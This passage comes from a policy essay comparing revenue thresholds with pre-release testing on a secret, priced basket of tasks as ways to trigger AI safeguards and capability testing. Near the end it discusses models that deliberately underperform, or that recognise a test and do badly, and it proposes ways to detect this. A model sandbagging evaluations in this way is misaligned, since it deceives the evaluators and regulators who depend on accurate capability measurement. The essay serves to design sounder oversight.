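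Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark for a company that wants to look impressive, because it has to find real customers. Under a safety threshold, however, a developer is better off looking less capable than it is. It can lower its revenue by turning customers away, which is much easier than finding them but still costs money, while deliberately failing a benchmark costs almost nothing.

### Three designs

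A regulator could use a money figure in three ways. It could require developers to add safeguards once their revenue passes a certain amount. It could treat that amount as a signal, and test the models of any company that passes it. Or it could have outsiders run each new model on a fixed basket of priced tasks before release, and require safeguards if the model's wage value is too high.

| Problem | Revenue as the trigger | Revenue as a signal for testing | Priced tasks before release |
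|---|---|---|---|
| Price changes move the figure | Remains | Remains, but can only bring a test forward or delay it | Removed, if the prices come from a base year |
| Developers shift or relabel sales | Remains | Remains, with less to gain | Removed |
| A harmless product earns a lot | The developer must add safeguards anyway | Testing clears it | A harmless model can still score high |
| The developer keeps the model for internal use | Missed | Caught, if the company's other sales are high enough and testers get access | Caught, if testers get access |
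| The dangerous skill has no market price | Missed | Caught, if the tests cover it and the company is above the figure | Missed |
| The model does badly on purpose | No effect | Remains | Remains |

Using revenue as a signal to start testing, rather than as a trigger for safeguards, helps mostly by reducing the burden of false alarms. Suppose three of ten developers have a dangerous model, and a revenue threshold of $500 million covers five developers, including two of those three. If the threshold is a trigger, three harmless developers have to add safeguards and one dangerous developer is missed. If it only starts testing, that developer is still missed, but the tests clear the three harmless ones. The regulator could then lower the threshold until it covered eight developers, including all three with dangerous models. That would require three more rounds of tests, whereas a trigger at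 the same level would impose safeguards on five harmless developers.

A warning system should trigger when either computation or the money figure is high. California and New York require both, which makes sense for laws meant to spare small companies but would leave more gaps in a warning system. A new laboratory's first model has no sales record, so research spending would be a better signal in that case. A small company that distills a strong model might not trigger any of these signals.

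This design needs a separate, direct test for each danger, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, because high revenue doesn't indicate which of them to expect. It therefore has the same weaknesses as those tests, including benchmarks that become less useful over time and laboratory trials that take months.

The priced basket does not use the developer's accounts. Outsiders would choose the tasks, keep them secret, and set their prices once, using one country and one base year. They would need the developer's strongest model, even if the developer uses it only internally, with its safeguards switched off and a large computing budget. Human experts would judge which results a client would accept. Grading one agent on the first version of the Remote Labor Index took up to 137 hours of evaluators' time, so a team of ten could have done it in two working days. Better work takes longer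 to check, but the grading could still be finished before a release.

The outside evaluators also have to be independent, because a developer that picks and pays its own evaluator will prefer a lenient one. Anthropic's framework suggests barring evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, having government agencies rate evaluators, and assigning highly rated ones at random in the most serious cases. These proposals are for evaluators of catastrophic risk, but they would work equally well for a priced basket.

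Independent evaluators could still underestimate a model that holds back. A developer could train its model to give up on the expensive tasks, or the model might recognize the test and do badly without being told to. Evaluators could check whether the results contradict the company's own records. If Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research work but fails at simple freelance programming, something is wrong with the test or the model. Evaluators could also fine-tune the model on similar tasks. A jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability.

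Whatever prices evaluators choose, the basket of tasks can't test whether a model could help make biological weapons or evade oversight. Evaluators could add harmless laboratory tasks, but pricing them at a technician's wage would give them very little weight in the total. If evaluators raised that weight to reflect the danger, the total would no longer measure what clients pay for work, so they might as well report the laboratory result separately.
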